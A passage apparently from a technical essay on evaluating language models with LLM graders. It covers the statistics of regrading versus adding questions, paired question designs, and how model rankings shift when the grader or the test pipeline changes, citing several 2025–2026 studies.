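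The 2 is there because both models' scores contain grading error. Suppose the true score difference between the models has a variance of 1.0 across questions, and the error in a single grading has a variance of 0.25.

| Questions | Gradings per answer | Gradings per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.087 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.074 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.071 |
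| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.039 |

Regrading the same answers reduces only the variance between gradings, while adding questions also reduces the variance between questions. Doubling the number of questions therefore reduces the total variance more than unlimited regrading does. New questions take more work than new gradings because someone has to write the reference answers, so a developer with a fixed set of questions may still want to grade each answer a few times.

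*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found the same pattern on real leaderboards. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline ten times at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, two runs gave different verdicts on 4.9% of the comparisons, but the top one, top three and top five models were the same in every run. Six of the nine pairs of models ranked next to each other were too close to separate statistically. Removing the run-to-run variation did not reduce that number, because the limit came from having only 500 questions.

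Both models should also answer the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect. Suppose each model's true scores have a variance of 1.5 across questions and a correlation of two-thirds, which gives the variance of 1.0 used above. If each model answered a different set of 200 questions, the variance of the difference would be 3.0 and the standard error would be 0.132 instead of 0.087. The developer would need about 467 questions per model to bring the standard error back to 0.087. Fiedler also keeps the pairing when computing confidence intervals, by resampling questions together with both models' answers.

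Adding more questions doesn't correct for unequal error rates. With 200 questions, B's false three-point lead is smaller than its standard error of about 4.7 points, so a careful developer would call it a tie. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the same developer would wrongly conclude that B is better.

### Do rankings survive a change of grader?

Different graders often rank models in nearly the same order. In *TutorCaseBench*, three graders from different companies marked 11 tutoring models against fixed rubrics. They agreed well on single criteria (kappa of 0.76 to 0.77), and their rankings were nearly identical (rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97). *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.847 between three graders and no sign that they favoured models from their own families. Four graders also ranked the leading models on How2Bench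 in the same order.

Other rankings change a great deal. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and compared the resulting rankings of nine systems with the users' votes.

| Grader | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
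| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain part of its result. The graders' errors were also partly specific to particular systems, which is the kind of error the last term of the *Skewed Score* equation represents. Users placed Claude Opus 4 seventh, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both placed it fourth. Collecting more verdicts didn't correct these errors. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce the users' preference reliably on 8 of 23 pairs, and Luna failed on 16. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce it reliably on 22 of the pairs. However, the votes record what users liked, so the smaller models may match users' preferences without being better at judging correctness.

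The choice of grader can also change the order of models on open-ended tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that graders' rank correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or lower, and that changing the grader often reordered the models. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, language-model graders favoured rankers built on language models so strongly that they reversed the order of two types of system.

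Ayyagari's results fall in between. The tau between different graders' rankings was 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval but 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard, where a length limit had cut off some answers. Of the 15 orderings Ayyagari expected, 12 held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8 held with every grader that tested them.

The signed-error rule explains much of this variety. A ranking holds when the true gaps between models are larger than the differences in how the grader treats them. Fixed criteria limit these differences, which fits the stable rankings on *TutorCaseBench* and How2Bench. Asking which answer is better lets each grader use its own criteria. *Omni-Persona* (2026) found a similar contrast within a single benchmark, where new graders barely changed the ranking on one measure but had more effect on another. Rank correlation is also high for widely spaced models almost regardless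 of the grader, so a high value is little evidence that the grader can correctly order two models that are close together.

Agreement between graders is weaker evidence than it seems because, as with panels, the graders may share the same error. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs with a clear human preference, including the one pair on which both were wrong. Checking with a second grader caught most of Luna's mistakes, but it gave a conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs.

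Other parts of a test besides the grader can also reorder models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) standardised the prompts, settings and scoring of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, and nine of ten models moved by at least three places on at least one of them. One benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break, which lowered Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points because it hadn't finished reasoning.

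When a terse model and one that writes tutorials have similar scores, the most useful check is to have people mark some of both models' answers to the same questions, then calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between A and B (90% against 70% specificity) requires about 60 wrong answers from each model. At their accuracies, that means marking roughly 200 answers per model. On a 200-question test, people would then have marked every answer, and the developer could rank the models on the human marks alone.
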